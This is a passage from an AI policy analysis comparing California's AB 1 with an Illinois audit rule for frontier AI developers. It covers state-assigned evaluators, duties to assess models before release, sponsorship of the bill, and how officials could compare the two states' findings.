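| When the outsider checks | Once a year | While embedded at the company |
| Duty to assess models | Only what the framework promises | Before internal use and before release |
| Which companies | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |

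State assignment of auditors is the feature of the Gujarat experiment that the Illinois rule most clearly lacks. An evaluator present before a release could also notice a skipped test in time for the company to run it, whereas a yearly auditor would usually find out after the release. Assignment alone doesn't guarantee honest reports, since evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to accept the staff's standards. The Gujarat experiment combined assignment with repeat checks.

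The assessment duty might affect testing more than the evaluators would. It would bring back something close to the duty in the vetoed SB 1047, and a company could not avoid it by writing a vaguer framework. How much testing it produced would depend on what counted as an adequate assessment and whether the evaluators could say that an assessment was inadequate.

AB 1 has stronger support than most bills at this stage. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the California Department of Justice is a sponsor, the Assembly's speaker is a co-author and some OpenAI employees have praised it. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but expects legislators to fix technical problems in it. The session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Both California and New York have dropped outside audits from AI bills before.

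If AB 1 passes in this form, California will choose the evaluators for the same developers that choose their own auditors for Illinois. Officials could then compare what each reported about the same company in the same year. If the Illinois auditors kept finding substantial compliance where California's evaluators found skipped tests, Illinois would have good reason to start choosing the auditors itself.
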